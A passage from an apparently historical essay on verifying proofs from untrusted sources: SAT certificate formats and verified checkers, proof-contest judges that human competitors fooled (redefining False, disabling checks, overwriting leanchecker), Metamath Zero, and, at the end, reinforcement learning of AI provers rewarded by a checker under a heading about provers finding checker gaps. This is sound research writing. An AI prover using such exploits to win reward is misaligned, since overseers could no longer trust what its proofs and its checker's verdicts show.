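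He also recommended replaying a proof in more than one system, but warned that this helps less if the systems share critical code or come from the same developers. Chow (2025) gives an example in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a question to Lean's users prompted by an audit of this kind. If two checkers both rely on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, an error in GMP could mislead both. Adams estimated that processing the whole of Flyspeck would take about a month, once somebody had reworked the Isabelle part so that HOL Light could read it.

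## From 2013: solver competitions that demand a checkable certificate

Adams had to extract his proof data from scripts whose authors had never planned to supply it. In a neighbouring field, the organisers of a competition for SAT solvers (programs for the satisfiability problem) had by then begun to require such data from the entrants.

A satisfiability problem consists of variables, which can be true or false, and a list of clauses, called a formula. A clause is made up of literals joined by "or" (written ∨), and a literal is a variable or its negation (written ¬). The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes at least one literal true in every clause. For example, the clauses a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ b form a satisfiable formula, because both are true when b is true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so a solver needs better methods than trying them all. Engineers use solvers to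 check hardware and software. They write clauses that describe a run of the system ending in an error, and if the clauses are unsatisfiable, no such run exists.

### Answers that had to be believed

When a solver answers "satisfiable", it prints the values it found, and a few lines of code can confirm that every clause has a true literal. The answer "unsatisfiable" is a claim about all 2ⁿ assignments to the formula's n variables, and for years solvers gave no evidence for it. Organisers could catch a wrong "unsatisfiable" if another solver found values that satisfied the formula. Otherwise, the wrong answer could be scored as correct.

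Heule, Hunt and Wetzler (2013), in *Efficient and Verified Checking of Unsatisfiability Proofs*, pointed to discrepancies in the results of even competition winners, and to a version of a common compiler that translated some solvers incorrectly. Such errors can occur even when a solver's author is honest. Competitions also reward speed, and a bug that makes a solver stop early and answer "unsatisfiable" makes it look fast.

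The rules of the SAT Competition (2013) began requiring solvers in the sequential tracks for unsatisfiable formulas to output a proof, and a formula counted only if the organisers' checker could verify the proof. A solver whose proof was rejected lost credit for that formula but was not disqualified. In 2016 the organisers extended the requirement to the Main track, so an "unsatisfiable" answer there no longer counted without a valid proof, according to their report *SAT Competition 2016*. Solvers in the other tracks still did not need to provide one. The related competition for hardware model checkers introduced certificates in one of its tracks in 2024, according to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025).

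### Reverse unit propagation

The simplest certificate is a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause. The empty clause has no literals, so nothing can make it true. The checker starts with the clauses of the formula, tests each new clause in turn and adds it if it passes. The test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP:

1. Assume that every literal of the new clause is false.
2. Look for a clause whose literals are all false except one that has no value yet. That literal has to be true, so record it, and repeat this step for as long as possible.
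3. Accept the new clause if at any point all the literals of some clause are false. Otherwise reject it.

Take these four clauses:

- Clause 1: a ∨ b
- Clause 2: a ∨ ¬b
- Clause 3: ¬a ∨ b
- Clause 4: ¬a ∨ ¬b

The clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b) and (not a or not b) each rule out one of the four ways to assign truth values to a and b, so together they are unsatisfiable. A certificate needs only two lines, the clause a and the empty clause.

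For the first line, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which leaves clause 2 with only false literals. The checker accepts a and adds it as clause 5. For the empty clause, the checker has nothing to assume. Clause 5 forces a to be true and clause 3 forces b to be true, which makes every literal of clause 4 false. The checker accepts the empty clause, which completes the proof.

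RUP is a small proof by contradiction. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) explains that a conflict means the existing clauses cannot all hold while the new one is false, so the new clause follows from them. The test is deliberately weak. If the author leaves out the first line, the checker rejects the empty clause, even though it follows from the four clauses, because none of them forces a value by itself. The checker never guesses a value, so the author has to supply enough intermediate clauses.

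Solvers produce these clauses anyway, because most guess values until they reach a contradiction, then "learn" a clause that rules out the guesses responsible. Learned clauses pass the RUP test, so the solver only has to write each one to a file. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) estimated that this typically takes ten lines of code. The organisers also accepted resolution proofs, which list the earlier clauses behind each new one. These are fast to check, but they can be huge and are hard to produce. Every participant chose a RUP-based format, and in 2014 the organisers settled on a single successor.

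This convenience for authors makes more work for the checker, which may have to propagate thousands of values to test one line. To reduce this work, certificates include deletion lines, which remove clauses the solver has stopped using. The checker doesn't need to test deletions, because an author can't use them to get a false claim accepted. Removing a clause can only make a formula easier to satisfy, so if the remaining clauses are unsatisfiable, the original ones were too.

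### Clauses that do not follow

Some solvers also add clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones. For instance, when several variables are interchangeable in a formula, a solver may fix an order among them to avoid searching equivalent cases, much as a mathematician writes "without loss of generality". RUP rejects such a step. DRAT, the format that became standard in 2014, has a second test for it, which *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) defines as follows.

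Let C be the new clause and l its first literal, called the pivot. For every existing clause D that contains ¬l, the checker removes ¬l from D and combines the remaining literals with C. If each of these combined clauses passes RUP, the checker accepts C.

Suppose the formula consists of a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ b, and the new clause is a. The formula does not imply a, since it also holds when a is false and b is true. Only the second clause contains ¬a. Removing ¬a leaves b, and joining b to the new clause gives a ∨ b. This clause is already in the formula, so it passes RUP and the checker accepts a.

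This is safe because if the existing clauses are satisfiable, they are still satisfiable after C is added. If some values satisfy the existing clauses but make C false, changing the pivot l to true makes C true, and this can only make clauses that contain ¬l false. For each such clause D, the combined clause passed RUP, so it was true before the change. Every literal in C was false then, so the combined clause must have contained a true literal of D other than ¬l. The change doesn't affect that literal, so D is still true.

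A DRAT line guarantees only that a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. That is enough to show that a formula is unsatisfiable when the certificate ends in the empty clause, but a judge can't treat a line from the middle as a theorem. In the example, the checker accepted the clause a, which the formula does not imply.

Heule's own checker, DRAT-trim, departs from the format by ignoring instructions to delete a clause with a single literal. It does this for efficiency and prints a warning. Heule notes that DRAT-trim can therefore reject a certificate that is valid under the format, or accept one that is invalid. The checker is still sound, because any certificate it accepts is a valid proof once the ignored instructions are removed.

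### Hints from a program that nobody has to trust

DRAT-trim is much simpler than a solver, but it still needs complicated data structures to find the next forced value quickly. A footnote in *The GRAT Tool Chain*, which describes a rival set of tools, reports several bugs in DRAT-trim, most of them since fixed. The obvious remedy is to prove a checker correct, but early verified checkers were far too slow. One took about a week to check a proof that DRAT-trim checked in about 1.5 seconds.

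Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, removed the searching from the final check. In their format, LRAT, each new clause comes with hints, which are the numbers of the clauses to use, in the order in which to use them. The certificate for the four clauses becomes:

| Number | New clause | Hints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | a | 1, 2 |
| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 |

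For line 5, the checker assumes that a is false and looks up clause 1. It strikes out the false literals, which leaves b, so b must be true. It then looks up clause 2, where striking out the false literals leaves nothing, and accepts the line. If the hints were 3 and 2 instead, clause 3 would still have two literals left, and the checker would reject the line without looking for a better clause. A wrong hint can therefore make the checker reject a valid line, but can't make it accept an invalid one.

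For lines that use the pivot test, the hints also list the clauses that contain ¬l. A dishonest or faulty author could omit the one clause that fails the test, so the checker has to search the whole current formula itself and reject the line if the list is missing any clause that contains ¬l. In the worst case, this search is the slowest part of the algorithm.

Solvers do not have to produce the hints. Usually, a solver writes a DRAT certificate, and DRAT-trim checks it, drops unnecessary lines and adds the hints. A small verified program then checks the result against the original formula, and only this program has to be trusted. DRAT-trim may turn an incorrect certificate into a correct one, for instance by dropping the incorrect line. This is harmless because the final certificate proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, which is what the judge wants to know.

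An experiment by Cruz-Filipe and colleagues shows the value of the last step. DRAT-trim, which is unverified, accepted and converted 225 certificates from a competition solver, 250 gigabytes in all. A verified checker rejected 11 of the converted files, nearly 5 percent, and a second verified checker accepted none of those 11. The researchers inspected the smallest by hand and found them invalid. The solver's answers may well have been right, since the fault could lie in the conversion alone, but the 11 files did not prove them.

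### What the verified checkers guarantee

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built one checker in Coq and one in ACL2, a proof assistant based on the programming language Lisp. The Coq theorem states that, for every formula and every certificate, if the checking function returns "true", then the formula is unsatisfiable. This holds even if the certificate is one that no honest solver would write, or was garbled when it was read. The theorem does not cover mistakes in reading the formula. Suppose the first of the four clauses were a ∨ b ∨ c. The formula would then be satisfiable, with a and b false and c true. A parser that dropped the c would turn it back into the unsatisfiable example, and the checker would correctly accept a proof about the wrong formula.

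Later checkers close this gap and rely on less unverified software. *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, by Lammich, describes an LRAT checker with a correctness proof in Isabelle that includes a grammar for formula files. The proof goes down to LLVM code, a low-level language that compilers use on the way to machine code. The checker can process a certificate while the solver is still writing it. *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, by Tan, Heule and Myreen, describes cake_lpr, whose proof goes one step lower, to the machine code that the processor runs. It reads LRAT and a stronger format called LPR. CakeML is a programming language with its own verified compiler.

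| Checker | What the proof covers | What a judge still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coq | The checking function | Translation into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, reading of the formula |
| ACL2 | The optimised Lisp code | The Lisp system, reading of the formula |
| Lammich's | Reading of the formula, checking, LLVM code | Translation from LLVM to machine code |
| cake_lpr | Reading of the formula, checking, machine code | The model of the processor and the file system |

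All four also depend on the hardware and on the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof. The theorem about cake_lpr guarantees only that if the program prints its success message, the formula in the file is unsatisfiable. The program may run out of memory instead. There is usually weaker evidence for completeness, which means that a checker accepts the certificates it should. Lammich, for example, tested this for his checker on a large set of benchmarks.

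The statement of correctness also has to be right. Here it is short and easy to read, so a reader can quickly answer Pollack's question, "What theorem is it?" *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* defines "satisfiable" in two lines: a choice of values satisfies a formula if every clause contains a true literal, and a formula is satisfiable if such a choice exists.

Speed varied a great deal between the first two checkers. On the 225 certificates, with different time limits, they did as follows:

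| | ACL2 | Coq |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificates verified | 212 | 161 |
| Total size | 205 GB | 88 GB |
| Total processor time | just under 17 hours | just under 3 weeks |
| Average speed | 207 MB per minute | 3 MB per minute |

The Coq version was slow mainly because Coq translated its purely functional data structures directly into OCaml, while the ACL2 version used faster ones that were also proved correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues report that the ACL2 checker was almost as fast as DRAT-trim, and sometimes faster. This comparison slightly favors the ACL2 checker, since DRAT-trim has to run first to supply the hints, but verification still adds no more than roughly the time the unverified check takes. Tan and colleagues likewise found no significant loss of performance from cake_lpr's stronger guarantees.

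### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023 entrants have been able to choose between several verified checkers. An entrant can pick the weakest, so this is safe only if every checker on the list is sound. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* for 2026 lists four verified pipelines, including cake_lpr and GRAT. In each, the solver writes its proof to a file as plain data. But the solver is the entrant's program and runs on the organisers' machines, so the organisers have to isolate it from the checker and the formula.

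*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a solver had 5,000 seconds per formula and the checking tools had 45,000. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. Memory was a harder limit, because the organisers had moved from machines with 128 gigabytes to machines with 30, and some runs crashed while checking big proofs.

The score counts the solver's running time but not the checker's, so a solver can score better by leaving work to the checker, as long as the checker finishes. Kissat, one of the leading solvers, writes certificates without hints. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe these certificates as easier to produce and more compact, but much slower to check. Their other solver, CaDiCaL, writes LRAT directly, but they call supplying hints for all its newer techniques a major challenge. Codel and colleagues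 asked whether a future track should add solving and checking times together.

The 2026 rules are stricter about invalid proofs than those of 2013. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, an incorrect proof of unsatisfiability disqualifies the solver. Solvers that use techniques without certificates can enter an Experimental track, but win an award only if they beat one of the Main track's top three. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* also lists separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which follow the same rules as the others. In the Main track, the organisers can accept results from such a solver without reading its code, because it must supply the same certificates.

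The Parallel track, however, requires evidence only when the answer is "satisfiable", so for now users have to trust the competition's fastest answers of "unsatisfiable". Parallel solvers run many searches at once and exchange learned clauses, so no single search has a complete proof. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe, gives an idea of how much requiring proofs reduces performance. The winner of the Main track solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, while the group's own parallel solver, Mallob, solved 300 within 1,000 seconds on 32 cores. A variant of Mallob that checked its proofs as it ran did markedly worse, but it also used CaDiCaL in place of Kissat, so checking may not account for the whole difference. At the SAT conference that summer, the group presented PalRUP, a format that lets many processors write and check parts of a proof simultaneously.

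### 200 terabytes, and what they leave out

The best-known large certificate is about colouring the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no x, y and z with x² + y² = z² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to n = 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. Their DRAT proof is about 200 terabytes, over a million times the size of the compressed Flyspeck proof that Adams replayed.

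The translation into clauses uses one variable per number, which is true if the number is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses, r₃ ∨ r₄ ∨ r₅ (not all blue) and ¬r₃ ∨ ¬r₄ ∨ ¬r₅ (not all red), and every other triple gives two more. Before the main search, the researchers simplified the formula, and this step needed a separate proof with 68,667 added clauses. An earlier Coq checker had verified the other SAT-related steps. The new one checked the simplification in 8 minutes and 25 seconds, and the ACL2 checker did so in under 9 seconds. The Coq checker spent about 15 seconds of its time confirming that the simplified formula was the one the solver had then worked on. The ACL2 checker did not yet make this comparison, without which the two parts of the proof could have been about different formulas.

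A SAT certificate does not cover the translation of the problem into clauses. If the program that writes the clauses omitted some triples, the result would still hold, because a colouring that is impossible under fewer restrictions is also impossible under more. But if it added a triple such as 3, 4, 6, the solver might prove the wrong formula unsatisfiable, and every checker would rightly accept the certificate. A reader can inspect the translation for the colouring problem in minutes, but the translation for a processor design is a large program that someone has to test or prove correct in a proof assistant.

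That proof needs a stronger logic, as does most of mathematics. A SAT formula has finitely many variables, so it can express that the numbers up to 7,825 have no suitable colouring, but not that there are infinitely many primes. A mathematical library needs statements about all numbers, functions and sets, along with induction and thousands of definitions that build on one another. The rules for checking such proofs are far more complicated than striking out false literals, so verified checkers for the logics of proof assistants are harder to build.

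## 2018 to 2020: online proof contests and Metamath Zero

Around 2018, websites began to let anyone on the internet submit proofs written for Isabelle, Coq or Lean. These proofs may contain code, whereas judges can accept a SAT certificate from anybody because it contains none.

Haslbeck and Wimmer (2019), in *Competitive Proving for Fun*, describe a contest site for Isabelle that is modelled on programming contests and grades every entry automatically. They argue that judging a proof should be easier than judging a program, because proof assistants are built to check proofs. But competitors only had to get Isabelle to accept a file, and in the first version this was sometimes easier than proving the theorem.

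### Three files, read in the wrong order

The server loaded three files for each task:

1. The organisers' definitions file introduces the terms of the problem, for example π(n) as the number of primes up to n.
2. The competitor's submission file proves a theorem with an agreed name.
3. The organisers' check file restates the challenge, for example that π(n + 1) − π(n) is 1 if n + 1 is prime and 0 otherwise. It proves this by citing the competitor's theorem.

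If Isabelle reached the end without an error, the competitor had solved the task. But Isabelle read the challenge last, in a session that the submission could already have changed.

Haslbeck and Wimmer tested the system on their colleagues in Munich's Isabelle group, who solved the problems within minutes and also got the server to accept proofs of False. One defined a new constant named False that meant "true". Isabelle kept the two constants apart internally, but the word "False" in the check file now referred to the new one. Another competitor switched off the test that stops definitions from depending on themselves, which allows a contradiction such as defining b as ¬b. A third changed how Isabelle translates formulas into programs, then had Isabelle "prove" a formula by running the resulting program.

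To stop the first trick, the organisers had Isabelle save a record of all existing constants and types at the end of the definitions file. Isabelle now reads the challenge using this record, so False keeps its original meaning whatever the submission defines. To stop the other two, they made a list of forbidden keywords, which covers commands that add axioms, change the code translation or access the ML environment in which Isabelle runs.

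The list would not have caught the new False, which needed only an ordinary definition, and the organisers could hardly forbid definitions. It works only if they think of every dangerous command in advance, which they had just failed to do in the trial. It also stops honest competitors from writing their own tactics in ML.

Isabelle also has a command, `sorry`, that accepts a statement without proof. A text search can find the word, but Haslbeck and Wimmer considered it more reliable to check Isabelle's record of which theorems depend on an oracle, Isabelle's term for a source of theorems that the kernel accepts without proof. Their second version used this record. The site was also used for homework, and they wanted students to be able to skip a step and still get credit for the rest. A normal Isabelle build fails if it contains `sorry`, so they added a variant that doesn't cause a failure,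 and awarded points only for theorems that don't depend on an oracle. This is sensible for teaching, but it means that only the oracle record distinguishes a proved theorem from a skipped one.

The second version, called Proving for Fun, also ran Isabelle in a sandbox and let other people connect further proof assistants. Experienced users connected Coq, Lean and HOL4. A contest in summer 2019 accepted solutions in Coq as well as Isabelle (*Proving for Fun*, 2019).

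### Asking the system which axioms it used

Codewars, a website of programming exercises, added theorem-proving tasks in the same period. According to its wiki page *Language Coq*, from June 2019, a solution passed if it compiled and Coq's report listed no axioms for the required theorems. Competitors could not even assume the excluded middle (every statement is true or false). *Language Coq* calls this a compromise that makes fully automated testing possible. With no axioms permitted, the judge only has to compare Coq's report with one fixed sentence.

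Codewars' *Lean* allows Lean proofs to use the usual classical axioms without restriction. Codewars had added Lean partly to attract mathematicians, who use these axioms routinely. The judge must compare the reported axioms with a list of permitted ones, which is slightly more work, but it rejects far fewer good proofs.

On the Lean community's forum, Shu (2020), in *Verifying proof of a particular theorem*, asked whether a teacher could check homework in a way that students could not hack. Patrick Massot replied that nobody had a bullet-proof method. Bhavik Mehta described the one Codewars used, in which a file that the student cannot edit states the theorem, cites the student's proof and has Lean list the axioms. He knew of no convincing way around it, but Donald Sebastian Leung pointed out that the submission could redefine the notation of the command that lists the axioms. This is the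 same trick as the one with False, applied to the axiom check instead of the theorem. Even if Lean's records are accurate, the judge reads them through a session that the author could have altered.

For Lean submissions, Proving for Fun instead ran leanchecker, a separate program that rechecks the finished proof. Leung thought this closed the known loopholes, including one in leanchecker that he believed had since been fixed. But Jannis Limperg noted that Lean's tactics could read and write files, so a submission could replace leanchecker on the judge's disk before the judge ran it.

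Limperg suggested a setting that would block file access in tactics. This would barely affect honest authors, since neither Lean's standard library nor its main mathematical library used the feature. Sebastian Ullrich objected that it is almost impossible to make restrictions inside a programming language secure, and advised running the whole Lean process in a sandbox. Reid Barton added that Lean would also have to remove its function for treating a value as if it had another type, which was much like the one Adams had found in OCaml, and that attackers would then turn to bugs in the interpreter. Limperg agreed that his setting could not replace a sandbox, but still thought it would be a useful extra obstacle.

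### Metamath: checking by substitution

A judge could avoid most of these problems by never running the author's code. Mario Carneiro designed Metamath Zero on this principle, also with a contest in mind. Carneiro (2019) imagines an organiser who writes down Fermat's Last Theorem and invites the world to send proofs. Some entrants act in bad faith, and some send gigabytes of machine-learned output. The verifier must accept a file only if the theorem follows from the organiser's axioms, and no file may make it overwrite its own memory or leak the organiser's data. Carneiro complains that proof systems often contain convenience features that can lead to a contradiction but that "no reasonable person would use". Someone then has to inspect each proof for misuse of these features, which defeats the purpose of a formal proof.

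He started from Metamath, which Norman Megill created in the early 1990s. Each step of a Metamath proof cites an axiom or an earlier theorem, and the verifier substitutes formulas for the variables in it, just as the checker for K and S did. The verifier also has to check that certain variables do not occur in certain formulas. For example, φ → ∀x φ is an axiom only if x does not occur in φ. Without this condition, an author could substitute x = 0 for φ and prove that if x is 0, then every number is 0.

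That is nearly the whole algorithm, and a programmer can implement it quickly. Metamath has over a dozen verifiers according to its home page, and Carneiro knew of 17, written in almost as many programming languages. Metamath's main library, set.mm, develops mathematics from the axioms of set theory and contains more than 30,000 proofs.

However, Metamath does not check two things that a judge would need checked. First, it treats a formula as a string of symbols. Suppose a library's grammar did not require parentheses around implications. The string ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ could then mean either ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥), which is true, or (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which is false. A verifier that compares strings would accept a proof of the true formula as a proof of the false one. In Wiedijk's examples of misleading displays, only the reader confused two formulas, but here the checker also fails to distinguish them. The grammar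 of set.mm is unambiguous, but Metamath does not require anyone to prove that a grammar is, and no program can decide this for every grammar.

Secondly, a definition in Metamath is an axiom. To define "there is exactly one", an author adds a new symbol and an axiom about it, and the Metamath standard does not require the axiom to be a mere abbreviation. Only one of the 17 verifiers, mmj2, could check this. A contest organiser would therefore have to either ban definitions or let entrants add axioms that assume the theorem they were supposed to prove.

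The README of Carneiro's project, *Metamath Zero*, calls these "not bugs", because a Metamath verifier checks exactly what it is specified to check. That is fair to the programmers but doesn't help a judge much. Sixteen separately written verifiers protect against coding mistakes, but they could all accept the same bad definition, because the specification they follow does not require the test.

### A specification without proofs

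Metamath Zero (MM0) keeps Metamath's method of substitution but stores formulas as trees and has a separate rule for definitions. It also uses two files. A person reads the specification (.mm0), which contains axioms and theorem statements but no proofs. The proof file (.mmb) is binary data from an untrusted author.

The logic of the first section makes a complete specification. This version is adapted from an example in Carneiro's thesis, also titled *Metamath Zero*:

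```
delimiter $ ( $ $ ) $;
strict provable sort formula;
term imp (P Q: formula): formula;
infixr imp: $->$ prec 25;

axiom K (P Q: formula): $ P -> Q -> P $;
axiom S (P Q R: formula):
  $ (P -> Q -> R) -> (P -> Q) -> P -> R $;
axiom MP (P Q: formula): $ P -> Q $ > $ P $ > $ Q $;

theorem self (A: formula): $ A -> A $;
```

The first line allows parentheses next to other symbols without a space. The second introduces a sort, or category of expressions, called "formula", and "provable" means that expressions of this sort can be axioms and theorems. The next two lines introduce implication and its arrow notation, with grouping to the right, so P -> Q -> P means P → (Q → P). The two schemes come next, followed by modus ponens, in which > separates the premises from the conclusion. The last line is the theorem that the author has to prove.

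Modus ponens is an ordinary axiom in MM0 because implication is not built into the system. MM0's own rules allow only three kinds of proof step: using one of the theorem's premises, applying an axiom or an earlier theorem, and replacing a defined expression with its definition. To apply a theorem, the verifier checks that each substituted expression has the right sort, that the substitution keeps variables separate where the theorem requires it, and that the proof has already established every premise.

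The verifier accepts if all of the following hold:

- The specification is well formed. It parses, and every expression in it has the correct sort.
- Each theorem in it has a proof from its axioms.
- The proof file adds no sorts, basic symbols or axioms.

The proof file may add its own lemmas and definitions. Definitions are safe because each one only abbreviates an expression that could be written out in full, and the verifier checks this. In the acceptance criterion, the axiom lines are the list X, the theorem lines are the statement s, and the proof file is the certificate c. For the example above, the author can submit the five-line proof from the first section, which uses K twice, S once and modus ponens twice.

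A specification can also leave a definition open and list only the properties it must have. For instance, the judge can introduce "and" without defining it, and ask for proofs that a ∧ b implies a, that a ∧ b implies b, and that a and b together imply a ∧ b. The author has to find a definition for which all three hold. This spares the judge some work, but the judge has to list enough properties. Without the third, the author could define a ∧ b as a statement that is always false, and the other two would hold trivially.

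Carneiro used set.mm to estimate how much reading the split saves. The library has 29 times as many theorems as definitions, and the average theorem is 4.7 times as long as the average definition, so leaving out the theorems removes more than 99 percent of the text. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the judge must read the definitions of the natural numbers and exponentiation, but not those of the modular forms used in the proof.

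Authors normally write their proofs in a separate proof assistant, Metamath One, which has tactics and produces the .mmb file. It can also produce the .mm0 file, but then an untrusted tool has written the one file that people need to trust. Carneiro found it better to write both the proofs and the .mm0 file by hand and let the software check that they match. He also runs the verifier as a separate process, so that a memory error in the proof assistant does not corrupt it, as it could in an LCF-style system.

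### One pass through the proof

An .mmb file is a list of short instructions that the verifier carries out in order. They build formulas, store and retrieve them, and apply axioms or theorems. As with LRAT's hints, the author's tool supplies every substitution, so the verifier never searches for one.

Suppose the proof applies K with A for both P and Q. The verifier has already followed instructions to build the formula A → (A → A). It now reads the statement of K from left to right and takes the formula apart as it goes:

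| Symbol in K | Part of the formula | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first arrow | A → (A → A) | Is this an implication? |
| P | A | Is this the formula supplied for P? |
| second arrow | A → A | Is this an implication? |
| Q | A | Is this the formula supplied for Q? |
| P | A | Is this the formula supplied for P? |

All five tests succeed, so the verifier marks the formula as proved.

In a real proof, the formulas supplied for P and Q may be enormous. Let F₁ be A → A, let F₂ be F₁ → F₁, and so on. Written out, F₅₀ contains more than a quadrillion copies of A, but it has only 51 different parts. The verifier stores each part once, as a record that points to smaller parts, and treats two formulas as equal only if they are the same record. It can therefore compare formulas of any size in one step. The author's tool must build each formula only once. If it builds two copies, the verifier treats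 them as different and may reject a valid proof, but the verifier never treats different formulas as equal.

Applying a theorem takes about as long as reading its statement. If the proof has length n and the longest statement has length m, the total work is at most proportional to m times n. Statements are usually short, so in practice the time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. The exception, which Carneiro describes as contrived, is a proof that repeatedly uses a lemma about as long as the whole file, which would make the work grow with n². A hostile author could do this on purpose, so a judge still needs a time limit. But the judge can work out an upper bound in advance from the size of the file, which isn't possible with kernels that evaluate functions.

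### 195 milliseconds

Carneiro translated set.mm into MM0. At the time, set.mm had about 590,000 lines and included 71 of the 100 well-known theorems on Wiedijk's list of targets for formal proof. The MM0 verifier checked the translation in 195 ± 5 milliseconds, using one thread of a 3.9 GHz Intel i7 processor and less than a megabyte of memory. The fastest Metamath verifier took 927 ± 28 milliseconds to check the original on the same kind of processor.

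Carneiro says that the comparison is not fair, because the translation adds information and rearranges the proofs to make them faster to check. He says the same about comparisons with the libraries of Isabelle, Coq and Lean, which took over an hour to compile. Much of that time goes into running tactics to construct the proofs, whereas MM0 proofs are constructed before the verifier runs. In a smaller project of his, which develops arithmetic in about 1,000 theorems, Metamath One took 306 milliseconds to compile the project and the verifier took 2 milliseconds to check it.

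The translation also left Metamath's definitions as axioms, so the run did not test whether they were harmless abbreviations, which is one of the gaps MM0 was meant to close. The time is still good evidence that the format is fast. But to accept a library like set.mm from a stranger, a judge would need a translation that turns these axioms into real MM0 definitions.

### Proving the verifier correct

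Carneiro's larger goal is a proof, written in MM0, that the machine code of an MM0 verifier is correct. The proof requires formal definitions of MM0, including how to read a specification file, and of what each processor instruction does. He chose Linux on x86-64, the type of processor found in most PCs. The verifier needs only about 25 of the roughly 1,500 kinds of x86-64 instruction. As in Appel's scheme, the processor model defines no next step for instructions it leaves out, so the proof has to show that the program never reaches one.

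Under the planned theorem, the program stops on every specification file, and if it reports success, all theorems in the file are provable from its axioms. The author's proof file does not appear in the theorem's statement. In the model, reading that file can return any sequence of bytes, so the theorem has to hold for all of them, including files designed to crash the verifier. The theorem covers soundness but not completeness, so users still have to run the verifier to see that it accepts good proofs.

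He could in principle have verified the processor too, but then the proof would apply only to that particular chip, which few people own. He points out in his thesis that if the author of the proof also supplied the chip, they could have hidden a backdoor in it.

Having a verifier approve its own correctness proof is circular, as Pollack had warned, and Carneiro compares it to a suspect vouching for their own honesty. He proposes that people also read the verifier. People and programs tend to make different mistakes, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either verdict alone. Reading the verifier is only practical if it is short, which is Carneiro's main argument for extreme simplicity.

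The proof does not exist yet. By 2019, Carneiro had written the definitions and the final statement but had proved only the underlying theory of arithmetic. By his *Metamath Zero dissertation defense* (2022), he had also designed Metamath C, a programming language whose compiler is meant to output a proof along with the machine code. The thesis describes the theorems about the compiler as work in progress and the file for the final theorem as mostly explorations. In July 2026, the *Metamath Zero* README still said that this file would "eventually" contain the proof.

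Until then, users have to trust a small verifier written in C, the compiler, and the operating system. MM0 is behind cake_lpr, the SAT checker whose correctness proof already covers its machine code. Other people have also written verifiers for MM0. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes one called mm0-zig, which runs in a web browser as part of a planned system for teaching logic, although the server and user interface are unfinished.

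### The price of simplicity

The history of Metamath suggests that the simplest possible verifier is not the safest one for checking proofs from untrusted authors. Metamath's verifiers are small partly because they rely on the library's authors to get the grammar and definitions right. To remove that assumption, Carneiro had to add a parser, trees and a rule for unfolding definitions. Even the MM0 proof format has a convenience feature, two optional instructions listed in his thesis that skip part of a proof so that authors can check unfinished work. These instructions set a flag that rightly makes the whole run fail, but soundness in a verifier that supports them then depends on that flag as well.

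Simplicity also makes more work for authors, most of whom write their proofs in richer systems. Translating from Metamath to MM0 is comparatively easy because the two logics are similar. The main difficulty is that Metamath allows two variables in a theorem to be the same variable, while MM0 requires them to be different, so one theorem can become several. A theorem with five such variables could need 52 versions. In practice, nearly all Metamath theorems require their variables to be different and need only one version.

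The differences from other logics are greater. In *Conversion of HOL Light proofs into Metamath*, Carneiro (2014) planned a two-stage conversion. The first stage translates the proof into a version of HOL Light's logic written in Metamath. The second builds a model of that logic inside set theory and uses it to transfer the proof there. In the opposite direction, proofs translated from MM0 to a format shared by several HOL systems grow about thirtyfold, according to the README. That growth might be manageable for a proof that takes a second to check, but not for one that takes a day.

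Translated theorems may also be about the wrong objects. Carneiro transferred a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers from Metamath to Lean through MM0. The result was about Metamath's natural numbers, so he then had to prove in Lean that they correspond to Lean's own. A judge who accepts translated proofs has to check for such mismatches. If the judge writes the challenge directly in MM0, a faulty translator can at worst cause a good proof to fail. But if a program translates the challenge from Lean, the judge must trust that program too.

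Translating proofs from Lean and Coq is also harder because their kernels compute automatically, and a translator would have to write out every step for a verifier that performs none by itself. The only importer the README lists takes proofs from Metamath. In his thesis, Carneiro considered the kernels of Coq, Lean and Isabelle so complicated that a verified verifier for them was "nearly impossible", though he later began one for Lean, called Lean4Lean. Most people who write formal proofs, and most of the AI systems trained to do so, use these richer systems, so the judges of their proofs have had to make the complicated kernels safe instead of replacing them.

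## 2025 and 2026: trained provers find the gaps in their checkers

A language model can learn to write proofs from a checker's verdicts alone. The model attempts a problem many times, the checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and a training program changes the model so that it writes more attempts like the accepted ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase a number called the reward. GasStationManager (2025), a pseudonymous Lean user, notes in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and AlphaProof all take their reward directly from a proof checker.

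### A reward computed by the checker

The arrangement is attractive because nobody has to grade the proofs. One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a challenge statement, and the model writes a group of attempts, say 32.
2. The checker gives each accepted attempt a score of 1 and each refused attempt a score of 0.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that attempts scoring above the group's average become more likely and the rest become less likely.

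DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization, which sets the strength of each adjustment to the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only one of the 32 attempts succeeds, the average is 1/32 and the standard deviation is about 0.174, so the successful attempt gets an adjustment of (1 − 1/32)/0.174, or about 5.6. If half of them succeed, each success gets an adjustment of 1. If all succeed or all fail, there is no adjustment.

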